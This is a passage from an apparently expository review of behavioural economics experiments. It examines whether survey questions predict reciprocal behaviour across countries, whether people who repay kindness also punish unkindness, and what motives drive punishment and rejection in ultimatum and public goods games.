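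*The Preference Survey Module: evidence on social preferences from Tehran* (Kosfeld and Sharafi, 2024) did include the hypothetical games. Among its 102 students, the hypothetical trust game correlated at 0.26 with the real one, the thank-you present at 0.14 and the statement about returning favours at 0.01. The measures of negative reciprocity were almost uncorrelated with punishing behaviour, at 0.06 for the hypothetical ultimatum game, −0.02 for willingness to punish and 0.05 for the statement about revenge.

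However, each study had about 100 people, too few to distinguish a useless question from a moderately useful one. The later study by Kosfeld and colleagues had nearly 400 students in each city and followed the Bonn procedure closely. The table gives the strength of each prediction as a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.50 means that students who scored one standard deviation above the mean on the question averaged half a standard deviation above the mean in the games.

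| | Positive: hypothetical game | Positive: Global Preference Survey score | Negative: hypothetical game | Negative: Global Preference Survey score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bonn** | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 | – |
| **Xiamen** | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| **Tehran** | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Nairobi** | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

(The first column allows for students' answers to the question about the present. The Bonn students had answered before the researchers split the question about punishment, so they have no comparable negative score.)

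In every city, the questions on positive reciprocity predicted behaviour better than the matching questions on negative reciprocity. In Nairobi only the hypothetical trust game had any predictive value, and in Tehran the negative score fell just short of conventional significance. Self-descriptions predict behaviour better than the two small studies suggested, but the negative score explains between 0.2 and 3 per cent of the variation in punishing in these three cities, so it is a poor predictor of what an individual will do.

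The hypothetical trust game may also match real play somewhat less well than it appears to. Half the students played for money first and answered the questions a week later, so they could have remembered what they had done and tried to be consistent. Kosfeld and colleagues found no strong evidence of this across the six preferences. For positive reciprocity, however, the correlation between the hypothetical and real games was clearly higher among students who had played first (0.46) than among those who had answered first (0.33), so the lower figure is the safer estimate.

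Comparing country averages raises further problems. In the Global Preference Survey's representative samples, Iran had the highest positive reciprocity of these four countries and Kenya the lowest. In the students' games, Kenya ranked highest and Iran lowest. The Kenyan students also scored highest on the survey questions, so the reversal seems to come more from who was sampled than from any difference between survey answers and behavior.

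### Lost in Tehran

A question that predicts reciprocal behaviour in one country may not do so when translated for another. Kosfeld and Sharafi found that a scenario in which a stranger helps you across an unfamiliar city, which had worked in Bonn, didn't significantly predict behaviour in Tehran, even after they changed the gift from wine to boxes of chocolates. A very similar scenario did predict behaviour there. In it, you need medical treatment abroad and have no cash, and a stranger in the waiting room gives you €100 to pay the doctor.

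Kosfeld and Sharafi suggest that the difference lies in local manners. Driving a lost stranger to their destination is unusual in Germany, so it shows great kindness, but in Iran it is common and almost expected. An Iranian who gives the driver a small present may be just as reciprocal as a German who gives a large one, but see less to repay. By contrast, nobody in either country expects €100 from a stranger, and in support of their explanation they point out that the Tehran students gave more generous presents in the medical scenario.

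The support for this idea is weak, although it is plausible and fits theories in which people respond to perceived kindness as well as to the size of a benefit. The stranger in the waiting room gives up about five times as much as the driver, so people anywhere might give a larger present in return. And when Kosfeld and colleagues asked 389 Tehran students about being lost, the question did predict their behaviour. Its coefficient was 0.16, compared with 0.13 in the smaller study, so the original failure was mostly due to too few students. The coefficient in Bonn was 0.29, so local manners could still explain part of the difference between Bonn and Tehran.

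### Why punishment is harder to predict

Manners can't explain why questions about punishment predict behaviour less well everywhere. One possible reason is that some students misunderstood the rules, but leaving out those who had made mistakes on test questions before play hardly improved the predictions. At least 83 per cent in each city answered correctly for the trust game, compared with 82 per cent in Xiamen, 61 in Tehran and 56 in Nairobi for the ultimatum game. The researchers corrected mistakes before play began.

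Another reason is that answers to the hypothetical ultimatum game bunch together. The median student in all three cities demanded €50 out of €100. An equal split is the obvious answer for anyone who values fairness, so the question barely separates people who would be mildly annoyed by a worse offer from people who would be furious.

Negative reciprocity may itself be more than one thing. When Kosfeld and Sharafi looked at the two games separately, students who called themselves willing to punish spent more on punishing defectors (a correlation of 0.23), but they didn't set higher minimum offers in the ultimatum game (a correlation of −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Averaging the two games, as the module does, hid the first correlation. In the larger study, a statistical procedure that groups questions by how people answer them put most statements about revenge in one cluster,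 most ratings of willingness to punish in another, and the real and hypothetical games in a third.

Researchers have not found a better question either. The best predictors in the smaller Tehran study included how much a student would pay a detective to find and punish someone who had behaved unfairly, and whether the student would play unfairly against an unfair opponent in sport. But selecting the best of many questions in a group of 102 tends to pick up flukes, and when Kosfeld and colleagues repeated the selection in each country, a different self-description of negative reciprocity came out best in each one.

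Answers to a question may predict behaviour outside the laboratory even if they don't predict behaviour in a game. In Kosfeld and colleagues' data, students who described themselves as generous were more likely to take part in charities, clubs and other social organisations, but donations in the experiment did not predict participation. The students reported both their generosity and their participation themselves, which favours the self-descriptions in this comparison. The researchers didn't make a similar comparison for reciprocity.

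The weakness of the negative questions matters less because the behaviour of these 1,167 students agreed with the questionnaires. The amount they returned in the trust games correlated at 0.01 with the combined measure of punishing. The amount returned was not just noise, since it correlated at 0.27 with donations to charity. The measure of punishing is more suspect, because its strongest correlation with any of the other five preferences was −0.18. If both measures were as unreliable as Falk and colleagues' small retest suggests, the true correlation between rewarding and punishing would probably lie between −0.11 and 0.15, far below the 1 that a single trait would produce.

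## Whether the people who return kindness are the people who punish

Kosfeld and colleagues found almost no correlation between rewarding and punishing in their games, but their main purpose was to test survey questions. Other researchers have measured both behaviours in the same people, for real money, to find out whether those who repay kindness also punish. Most found no link, but a large experiment in Bonn found a modest one. Researchers also commonly observe that the people who contribute most in public goods games do most of the punishing, which suggests a link.

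### Rejecting offers and returning trust

Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, found that people's tendency to reject unfair offers didn't correlate with their kindness in other games, including how much they returned to someone who had trusted them. The other games were the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another who has no say. Supporters of strong reciprocity used to cite the ultimatum game as central evidence because a responder who turns down a greedy offer seems to care about fairness, and someone who cares about fairness should also repay trust.

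Yamagishi and colleagues inferred from participants' answers to questions after the games that people reject low offers to avoid accepting an inferior position. If so, rejection is closer to self-assertion than to a love of fairness, and there is no obvious reason why people who repay trust should reject low offers more often than others.

*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. Economists often call costly rejection "altruistic punishment", because the next person to deal with the proposer may get a better offer. If altruism were the motive, the extraordinary altruists should have rejected more often. One questionnaire on altruism did predict rejection, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on it than the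 comparison group, so it probably didn't measure what set them apart.

### Using many games as a benchmark

A lack of correlation between people's behaviour in two games is hard to interpret because each game measures behaviour unreliably. One solution is to have everyone play many games and use the correlations within each kind of behaviour as a benchmark. If returning trust and punishing defectors come from a single disposition, returning trust should predict punishment about as well as it predicts other cooperative acts.

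In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, a general tendency they called the "cooperative phenotype". Decisions to punish were also correlated with each other, but they formed a dimension separate from cooperation. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) confirmed that cooperation correlates across games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Cooperation was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States, the two countries where the researchers could track it.

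The most thorough repetition of the 2014 study is *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (Claessens, Sibley and colleagues, 2023). Its 991 participants, whose average age was 52, came from a long-running national survey in New Zealand. Each played eight one-shot games online with other participants, made a decision for every role, and learned the results only at the end. They earned an average of about NZ$25 from the games, plus a NZ$20 fee.

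Three games measured cooperation: the dictator game, the trust game and the public goods game. Three others measured punishment. One was the ultimatum game, and another let a bystander pay to punish a player who had taken money from someone else. In the third, two players started with 100 points each, and each could send 30 to the other, which the experimenters doubled. If only one player sent points, she had 70 left and the other had 160. She could then spend up to 10 points to punish the other player, who lost 5 points for each one she spent. Spending all 10 left her with 60 and the other player with 110. The remaining two games tested whether players could coordinate on a joint project that paid off only if everyone contributed.

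Most of the cooperative decisions correlated with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.29, and all the punishing decisions did, at between 0.11 and 0.49. Most correlations between a cooperative decision and a punishing one were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.06 or a little more is statistically significant, so nearly all the correlations within each kind of behaviour were stronger than the typical correlation between the two kinds. Noise can't explain this difference, because it would have weakened both sorts of correlation.

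Claessens and colleagues also ran a principal components analysis, which summarises many measures by a few underlying dimensions. It produced one dimension for cooperation and one for punishment. The correlations between individual decisions are better evidence of whether the two are related, because the version of the analysis they used forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated.

These studies test a slightly broader idea than reciprocity. Giving in the dictator game is plain generosity, and a bystander who punishes a thief isn't retaliating for anything done to her. But the trust game and the two-player punishment game fit the definitions of positive and negative reciprocity, and Yamagishi and colleagues looked specifically at trust that people reciprocated.

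### Why cooperators do most of the punishing

This may surprise anyone who has run a public goods experiment, where most punishment usually comes from people who contributed a lot and falls on people who contributed less. *Conducting interactive experiments online* found this pattern both in laboratory participants, who punished at 17 per cent of their opportunities, and in participants recruited over the internet, who punished at 7 per cent. The wider the gap between the two contributions, the more often and the more heavily people punished.

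This pattern is not good evidence of a single disposition, because contributing is not a good measure of positive reciprocity. Conditional cooperators may not contribute if they are pessimistic about what others will contribute, and free riders may contribute because they fear punishment. Contributing also gives people a reason to punish. Most people who punish low contributors compare others' contributions with their own, so by that standard a person who contributes nothing has nobody to punish.

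Together these effects can produce a strong correlation between contributing and punishing even when the underlying dispositions are unrelated. Suppose 100 people play a public goods game once, with punishment. Sixty are conditional cooperators and 40 are free riders, and half of each type will punish anyone who gives less than they do. Sixteen of the conditional cooperators are pessimistic about what others will give, so they give nothing. Twenty of the free riders contribute because they fear punishment. If every contributor meets someone who gave less, the results are as follows.

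| | Contribute | Contribute and punish | Give nothing | Give nothing and punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60 conditional cooperators** | 44 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| **40 free riders** | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| **Everyone** | 64 | 32 | 36 | 0 |

A researcher who saw only what people did would conclude that all 32 punishers were cooperators. Contributing and punishing would correlate at 0.51, although willingness to punish is equally common among real cooperators and free riders. Ten of the apparent strong reciprocators would be free riders who contributed out of fear.

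Expectations can also affect punishment more directly. A player who expected the others to give 15 tokens will probably be angrier when one of them gives 5 than a player who expected 5. If the more optimistic player is a conditional cooperator, her optimism will also have led her to contribute more.

In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) varied whether participants in a prisoner's dilemma met partners who mostly cooperated or partners who mostly defected. Participants with cooperative partners cooperated more and punished defection more. An experiment that combines data from cooperative and uncooperative groups could therefore find that cooperators punish more, even if the two tendencies were unrelated within each group. Cooperative partners also led participants to punish cooperation more, so not all of the extra punishment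 was a response to unkindness.

### Classifying people before they can punish

Weber and colleagues designed their experiments to separate a person's disposition from her expectations and fears. In their first study, 184 students at the University of Nottingham began with a public goods game that had no punishment. The students planned how much they would give in response to each possible average contribution by the other players, and these plans could determine what they actually paid. Weber and colleagues used the plans to classify 49 per cent of the students as conditional cooperators and 27 per cent as free riders, who planned to give nothing in every case. They left out the remaining students, who fitted neither description.

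Without learning any results, the students then joined new groups for a second game, which they played only once. In the sessions where this game had no punishment stage, the classification predicted behaviour well. The conditional cooperators contributed an average of 7.4 tokens out of 20, while the free riders contributed 1.9, and 78 per cent of the free riders contributed nothing.

In the other sessions, students could spend up to 5 units of money to punish each of the other players, and each unit spent destroyed 2 of the target's units. Free riders now expected higher contributions from the others and contributed nearly as much themselves, whereas conditional cooperators hardly changed. Anyone who saw only these contributions would have had trouble telling the two types apart, as in the invented example.

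After seeing what the others had given, free riders punished at least as much as conditional cooperators did. Weber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 272 students and two punishment ratios. A random draw set each student's ratio after everyone had contributed, so the ratio couldn't affect contributions. The table covers students who met someone who had contributed less than they had. The percentages are as reported, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them.

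| Amount destroyed per unit spent | Free riders who punished | Conditional cooperators who punished | Average spent by free riders | Average spent by conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (study 1)** | 4 of 7 (57%) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| **3 (study 2)** | 12 of 17 (71%) | 37 of 62 (60%) | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| **1 (study 2)** | 9 of 23 (39%) | 16 of 56 (29%) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

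The comparison in study 1 rests on 46 people, only seven of them free riders. If one of the four free riders who punished had not, their rate would have fallen from 57 to 43 per cent, almost exactly the rate among conditional cooperators. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from free riders punishing 26 percentage points less often to 53 points more often. The result contradicts the prediction that free riders never punish, which Weber and colleagues set out to test, but it doesn't rule out a moderate link between cooperating and punishing in either direction.

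The second study narrows the range considerably. Averaged over all three comparisons, free riders punished about 11 percentage points more often than conditional cooperators, with an interval from about 4 points less to 27 points more. Conditional cooperators are therefore unlikely to punish much more often than free riders once someone has taken advantage of them. Both types reported similar anger at low contributors. Weber and colleagues found only one difference in how the two types punished. In the first study, when the rest of the group contributed more, conditional cooperators became more likely to punish a low contributor and free riders became less likely to.

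Models with a single weight have the most trouble explaining the students who could destroy only one unit for each unit they spent. Nine of the 23 free riders in this position paid to do so. Contributing gives the others 2 units for every 1 the contributor loses. A free rider could have a positive weight that is too small to make that exchange worthwhile, and she might still be willing to destroy 3 units for every 1 she loses. But with a weight that small, she should not pay 1 to destroy 1 unless she sees low contributions as at least twice as unkind as high contributions are kind. Fehr and Schmidt's theory can't easily explain these free riders either, because punishing at that ratio leaves the gap in income unchanged.

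### The free riders who drop out

Weber and colleagues' comparison has a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't remove. It leaves out students who contributed nothing in the second game, because they couldn't meet anyone who had contributed less. In the first study, this excludes 15 of the 22 free riders who could punish, but only 10 of the 49 conditional cooperators. The remaining free riders had contributed to the project, most of them probably out of fear, and had then seen someone else contribute less.

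When everyone of each type is counted, the order reverses. Across the two studies, 35 per cent of conditional cooperators punished someone who had contributed less than they had, compared with 26 per cent of free riders. In the invented example, where the two types are equally willing to punish, the figures are 37 and 25 per cent. A gap this size could be due to chance in a sample of about 300, but it matters for interpreting the strongest evidence on the other side.

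That evidence comes from Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, who studied 628 people in Bonn. They identified conditional cooperators and free riders by the same method as Weber and colleagues. In a second game, participants contributed and then saw eleven screens, each with a different set of contributions by the other three players. One set was real and ten were hypothetical. Only decisions about the real set affected anyone's earnings, but participants didn't know which it was, so they had reason to take all eleven seriously. Each person made 33 decisions about punishment, enough to show a pattern, whereas most experiments record only a few.

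| | Punish low contributors more | Never punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 55% | 35% |
| **Free riders** | 32% | 56% |

(The rest punished without any clear pattern or punished high contributors more.)

This is a real link, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2 for any likely mix of the two types. Errors in classifying people would tend to make it look weaker than it is. Still, the exceptions are far too common for a single trait. Nearly a third of free riders punished low contributors, and more than a third of conditional cooperators never punished anyone. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), a review of why people punish, cites Albrecht and colleagues among the evidence that punishers needn't be cooperators. The data support that conclusion, but they also show that cooperators were more likely to punish.

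Conditional cooperators may have punished more often than free riders because their dispositions differ, or because some free riders contributed nothing. Albrecht and colleagues report that people who punished low contributors nearly always punished those who gave less than they did. A free rider who gave nothing would then have had nobody to punish, because nobody could have given less. If 58 per cent of free riders contributed something, and those who did were as likely to punish as conditional cooperators, about 32 per cent of all free riders would have punished, which is the observed figure. This calculation assumes that nearly all conditional cooperators contributed, and it shows only that the explanation is possible.

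Omar retaliated against his landlord because the landlord had taken something from him. In a public goods game, though, he would probably contribute nothing. Nobody could then take advantage of him, so an experimenter might well record him as someone who doesn't punish.

Albrecht and colleagues also describe field research on communities that manage forests together. Conditional cooperators reported spending more time on patrols than selfish people did, and the researchers concluded that these cooperators were more willing to make sacrifices to enforce the rules. But patrolling is closer to contributing than to taking revenge, because it takes time, protects a forest that everyone uses, and doesn't require that anyone has wronged the patroller. The people who patrol may simply be those who contribute to shared work in general.

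### Taking away the fear of punishment

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, separated the two behaviours by making a minority of players immune to punishment but still able to punish others. On average, the immune players learned to stop cooperating, although the people around them kept contributing a great deal. The immune players often continued to punish.

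This experiment fills part of the gap that Weber and colleagues left by showing that people withhold their own contributions while they punish others. It also shows how much of the cooperation in such games depends on fear of punishment, since players whose high contributions would have marked them as cooperators stopped contributing once they could no longer be punished.

The immune players' punishment may not have been negative reciprocity, though. They had time to learn, so even a purely selfish player might have punished to profit from larger contributions later. The students in Weber and colleagues' experiment had no such motive, because their game ended as soon as they had punished. In both experiments, people punished without any sign of a disposition to repay kindness.

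Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that some people classified as conditional cooperators may be less committed to repaying kindness than their stated plans suggest. A conditional cooperator surrounded by generous contributors should keep contributing even if no one can punish her, but on average the players who were immune to punishment did not. If even careful classifications misidentify some people as conditional cooperators, a real link between rewarding and punishing would look weaker than it is.

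### Generous people who punish and generous people who don't

The largest recent experiment measured generosity rather than positive reciprocity, but it suggests why overall correlations tend to be so small. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, recruited 2,010 people, chosen to be representative of the British and US populations. In each of six games, another player could steal 20p from someone or do nothing. Participants decided whether they would pay 10p to reduce that player's earnings in each case, making twelve decisions in all. The games differed in who lost the money, who was richer afterwards and how much 10p would reduce the player's earnings.

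A week later, the same people made fifteen choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The stranger had done nothing for them, so these choices reveal concern for others rather than a wish to repay.

About 43 per cent of participants never punished anyone, and more generous people were more likely to be in this group. But more generous people were also more likely to follow what Claessens and colleagues call an egalitarian strategy, punishing only when it would make everyone's earnings more equal. Less generous people were more likely to punish seemingly at random. These links were small to moderate, and only 62 per cent of participants said afterwards that they believed their decisions had affected real people, so some choices may have been careless.

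Some generous people punish because they dislike inequality, while others refuse to punish because they dislike harming anyone. A single correlation between generosity and the amount of punishment would mix these groups together, and the two could cancel out. A correlation near zero would then accurately describe the population but hide the group in whom kindness and punishment have a common source.

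## What people express when they punish or reject an offer

The generous people who punished only to even out earnings weren't taking revenge, but most experiments would put them in the same group as Omar. If people often reject offers or pay to punish for reasons other than revenge, we may learn little about revenge from a weak correlation between rewarding and punishing.

### Four reasons to turn down money

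Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder rejects it. She may be punishing him for an unkind intention, which is negative reciprocity in the strict sense. She may dislike inequality, and prefer nothing for both of them to $8 for him and $2 for her. She may be venting anger, or protecting her self-respect because taking the money would feel like accepting an insult. Or she may be spiteful, wanting to have more than other people however they have treated her, and so prefer both getting nothing to having $6 less than he does.

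All four motives lead to the same rejection, so experimenters separate them by changing one feature of the game at a time.

| Motive | The proposer had no fairer option | Rejecting costs the proposer nothing | Punishing costs as much as it takes away | The responder divides the money herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaying unkindness** | rejects less | accepts | still punishes | no prediction |
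| **Disliking inequality** | no change | accepts | stops punishing | shares |
| **Anger or self-respect** | probably rejects less | still rejects | still punishes | no prediction |
| **Spite** | no change | accepts | stops punishing | keeps everything |

Intentions matter, since responders in the experiment that Falk and Fischbacher describe rejected an 8–2 split less often when the proposer's only alternative was 2–8. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders also reject less often when they believe a computer made the offer. But that result fits every row of the table, because a computer has no intentions, can't insult anyone and doesn't get richer.

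### Refusing when it hurts nobody else

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. If she rejects $2 out of $10, he still has $8 and she has nothing. In the private impunity game, he also never learns that she refused.

Vengefulness, however strong, can't explain a refusal in the private game, because the responder can't change the proposer's earnings. In the one-weight models, that leaves only her own $2 to consider, so she accepts. Dislike of inequality can't explain a refusal either. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her and rejecting is worth −8α, so she accepts whatever her α. A spiteful responder also accepts, since refusing would put her $8 behind the proposer instead of $6.

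Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in the private version, where a refusal couldn't serve as a reproach. They explain this with Frank's idea of commitment, in which anger makes people ignore the immediate consequences and, over time, gives them a reputation for not accepting bad treatment.

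The responders might still have been refusing for the benefit of the experimenters, who handled their decisions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* by having some students decide unobserved. Each of 427 students at a Chinese university carried an envelope containing an offer and the money into a cubicle, took the money or left it, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. When the offer was 2 yuan out of 10 and the proposer would supposedly never find out, 58 per cent refused with an experimenter watching and 31 per cent refused alone. Of those who were alone but believed the proposer would be told, 53 per cent refused.

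So an audience explains much of the refusal, but nearly a third of the students refused even without one. Refusing meant giving up only 2 yuan, about 30 US cents. Anger at unfairness may not be the whole explanation, either. When students in the fully private condition said how they would respond to every possible split, 26 per cent said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10. Only 8 per cent would have refused an equal split, so they weren't answering at random. Some people may not want to take part in a lopsided deal, even one that favours them.

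### Anger without rejection

A later experiment found far fewer refusals. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), 156 students in Utrecht played 48 rounds, half of them ultimatum games and half impunity games. Proposers could offer an equal split or an 80–20 split, and didn't know which game they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders had no reason to expect worse treatment in one game than in the other. They rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

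The responders nevertheless reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game. Electrodes on their faces picked up slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict who would reject. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject offers to affect the proposer's earnings, and that anger doesn't override this aim. Anger may still motivate revenge, with people acting on it only when revenge will achieve something. Angry revenge is still negative reciprocity, so only refusals that aren't aimed at the proposer distort the measure.

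If everyone who refuses in an impunity game would also refuse in an ultimatum game, such refusals account for about half of ultimatum rejections in Yamagishi and colleagues' data and about a fifth in Buskens and colleagues'. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from offers made by real proposers. Buskens and colleagues suspect that the preset offers in earlier experiments made responders doubt that their choices affected anybody. But their own responders each played 24 impunity games, and refusing on principle costs more when it has to be done repeatedly, which may also have lowered their figure. Repetition can't be the full explanation, since one of Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments also used repeated decisions.

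Another way to test the role of anger is to give responders a different way to express it. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, let some responders send the proposer a written message along with their decision. Among those offered $4 or less out of $20, 12 of the 20 who couldn't send a message rejected the offer, compared with 6 of the 19 who could. One responder accepted $4 and wrote "Thanks For Nothing." The difference in rejection rates is only just significant on a one-sided test, and it doesn't separate anger from revenge, because a rude note also punishes the proposer and lets the responder keep the money. The result does suggest that some people reject an offer mainly to tell the proposer what they think of him.

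### Revenge, equality or getting ahead

Being cheated usually leaves the victim both wronged and poorer than the cheat, which makes revenge hard to distinguish from a dislike of inequality. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, varied whether cheating left the victim with less money than the cheat. Victims punished cheats only when it did. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, points out that no victim in that experiment ended up with less than the other player without also having money taken. People might therefore be punishing the theft, but only when it leaves them worse off than the thief.

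A more direct test is to prevent punishment from narrowing the gap in earnings. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) used a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players could pay to punish one another afterwards. In one version, each token spent took away 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the other, each token spent took away only one, so the difference in earnings between the punisher and the person punished stayed the same.

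| Tokens taken away per token spent | Cooperators who punished defectors | Defectors who punished defectors | Defectors who punished cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5 or 3⅓** | 50 of 73 (68%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| **1** | 28 of 47 (60%) | at most 1 of 46 | at most 1 of 46 |

The cooperators kept punishing when it could no longer reduce inequality, and spent about two and a half times as much on it. Revenge, unlike dislike of inequality, explains this. The defectors had punished cooperators and defectors alike. All but one stopped once punishing could no longer put them further ahead, as we would expect if they punished out of spite.

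In *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) had 320 people in Nice play a public goods game once. In half the groups, an unannounced tax redistributed some earnings before anyone could punish. People who had shown more dislike of inequality in an earlier task didn't punish low contributors more, and the tax didn't reduce total punishment. Self-described negative reciprocity did predict punishment. Inequality seemed to matter only when players had started with very different sums. Then, without the tax, participants punished richer players more heavily, but Andersson and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

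### How much rejection is spite?

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, compared people's rejections with what they gave in a dictator game. They studied 754 adults, chosen to represent a city's population, and 623 students. In both samples, people who gave half and people who gave nothing were more likely to reject every unequal offer than those who gave something in between. About 70 per cent of the rejecters had given half, and around 16 per cent nothing.

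A person who gives nothing and rejects unequal offers can't be purely selfish, but may be motivated by revenge rather than spite. Brañas-Garza and colleagues regard this combination as an unmistakable sign of spite, but Omar would also behave this way. He gives nothing to a stranger who has done nothing to him, and he rejects unequal offers because he won't put up with being short-changed. Someone who minds being behind but not being ahead would do the same.

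Low offers are better evidence of spite, since a proposer acts before anyone has treated him badly. In *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (2015), Espín and colleagues asked 713 residents of Granada to choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and had them play both roles in the ultimatum game. The most impatient people demanded about 6 per cent more of the total than the most patient, and offered about 4 per cent less. Someone who rejects low offers out of fairness should make fair offers, so impatient people's rejections don't look like a defence of fairness. They don't look like poor strategy either, because impatient people could expect to earn about as much as everybody else, while their partners could expect to earn less. But the effects are small, and the choices about waiting were hypothetical.

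Concern for others explains these rejections even less than fairness does. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues tested 16 extraordinary altruists, each of whom had given a kidney to a stranger, and found that they rejected unfair offers no more often than 28 controls did. After an adjustment for education, the donors were if anything slightly more willing than the controls to accept the worst offers. With so few donors, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

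The questionnaire that did predict rejection asks about everyday courtesies, such as holding doors open and letting others go first in a queue. In a separate survey, respondents rated both these courtesies and costly punishment as fairly common and desirable, but donating a kidney to a stranger as rare. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues infer that some people reject unfair offers because they are attached to social norms, a motive distinct from wanting to help or to get even.

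### Whether mixed motives hide a single trait

These findings support an objection to the previous section's evidence, which is that grateful people may be vengeful too, but spiteful people also punish and are rarely grateful, so the two groups cancel out. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found what looks like this pattern among 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs. People who rejected unfair offers were no more or less cooperative in seven other games than people who accepted them. But the rejecters who would also pay, as bystanders, to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly were well above average in cooperation, and the other rejecters were well below.

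Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's results support the same conclusion. Cooperating and punishing defectors correlated at about 0.28 when punishing could increase a player's lead. The correlation rose to about 0.62 when punishing couldn't do this, a condition that removed the spiteful punishers.

Neither result holds up well as evidence of a single trait. The table gives the average cooperation score of all four groups in the Tokyo experiment, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is roughly one standard deviation. (The figure for people who did neither follows from the published averages.)

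| | Punished as a bystander | Didn't punish as a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected unfair offers** | 0.35 (144 people) | −0.33 (119 people) |
| **Accepted unfair offers** | 0.53 (61 people) | −0.29 (129 people) |

Bystander punishment distinguishes cooperative from uncooperative people equally well whether they accepted or rejected unfair offers. Among people who made the same choice about punishing as bystanders, those who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative than those who accepted them. The experiment therefore links cooperation with defending other people, not with retaliating on one's own behalf. The link with defending others may not be general, because the New Zealand experiment by Claessens and colleagues found that punishment, including by bystanders, was largely unrelated to cooperation.

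The correlation of 0.62 has a different weakness. It comes from comparing cooperators with defectors, who were not equally provoked, since a defector whose partner also defects has been treated no worse than he treated others. Weber and colleagues compared free riders and conditional cooperators who had all given more than someone else, and at the same one-for-one rate the free riders punished at least as often. The numbers were small, but this comparison removes both spite and the difference in provocation, and it shows no remaining link between cooperating and punishing.

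The cancellation objection also requires spite to be negatively correlated with positive reciprocity, almost exactly as strongly as revenge is positively correlated with it. Suppose that revenge and spite are unrelated and each accounts for half the variation in a measure of punishment. The measure's correlation with positive reciprocity is then 0.71 times the sum of the two motives' own correlations with it. If revenge correlates at 0.30 and spite at −0.30, the result is zero. If spite is unrelated to positive reciprocity, the result is 0.21, which a large study would easily detect. This near-exact balance would have to hold both in German questionnaires about revenge and in games played in China, Iran and Kenya, although Brañas-Garza and colleagues expect the mix of fair and spiteful punishers to differ greatly between societies.

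Imperfect cancellation is more plausible, and would leave a modest link in some samples. In Buskens and colleagues' experiment, responders who cared more about other people's earnings rejected 46 per cent of unfair ultimatum offers, while more individualistic responders rejected 27 per cent. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found no such overall difference, but their sample was much smaller.

Measures of positive reciprocity also capture more than one motive. People in a trust game may return money partly out of generosity and partly to express thanks that they have no other way to convey. Xiao and Houser suggest that they might return less if they could send a note. A cleaner test would measure both kinds of reciprocity in the same people. Positive reciprocity would be how much more they return to someone who trusted them than they give to someone who didn't. Negative reciprocity would be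 how much they pay to punish someone who cheated them when punishing can't improve their relative position.

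## Whether unkindness is answered more strongly than kindness

According to *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018), most economists who have compared the two kinds of reciprocity believe that the negative kind is stronger. This belief conflates two possible asymmetries. People may give up more to punish an unkindness than to reward an equally large kindness, or they may care more about whether an unkindness was deliberate than about whether a kindness was.

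Suppose Priya spends £3 on a present for a colleague who deliberately saved her £20, but nothing if he did it by accident. If a colleague deliberately costs her £20, she spends £5 on getting back at him, or £4 if he did it by accident. Priya responds more strongly to harm, but intentions make a bigger difference to how she responds to help.

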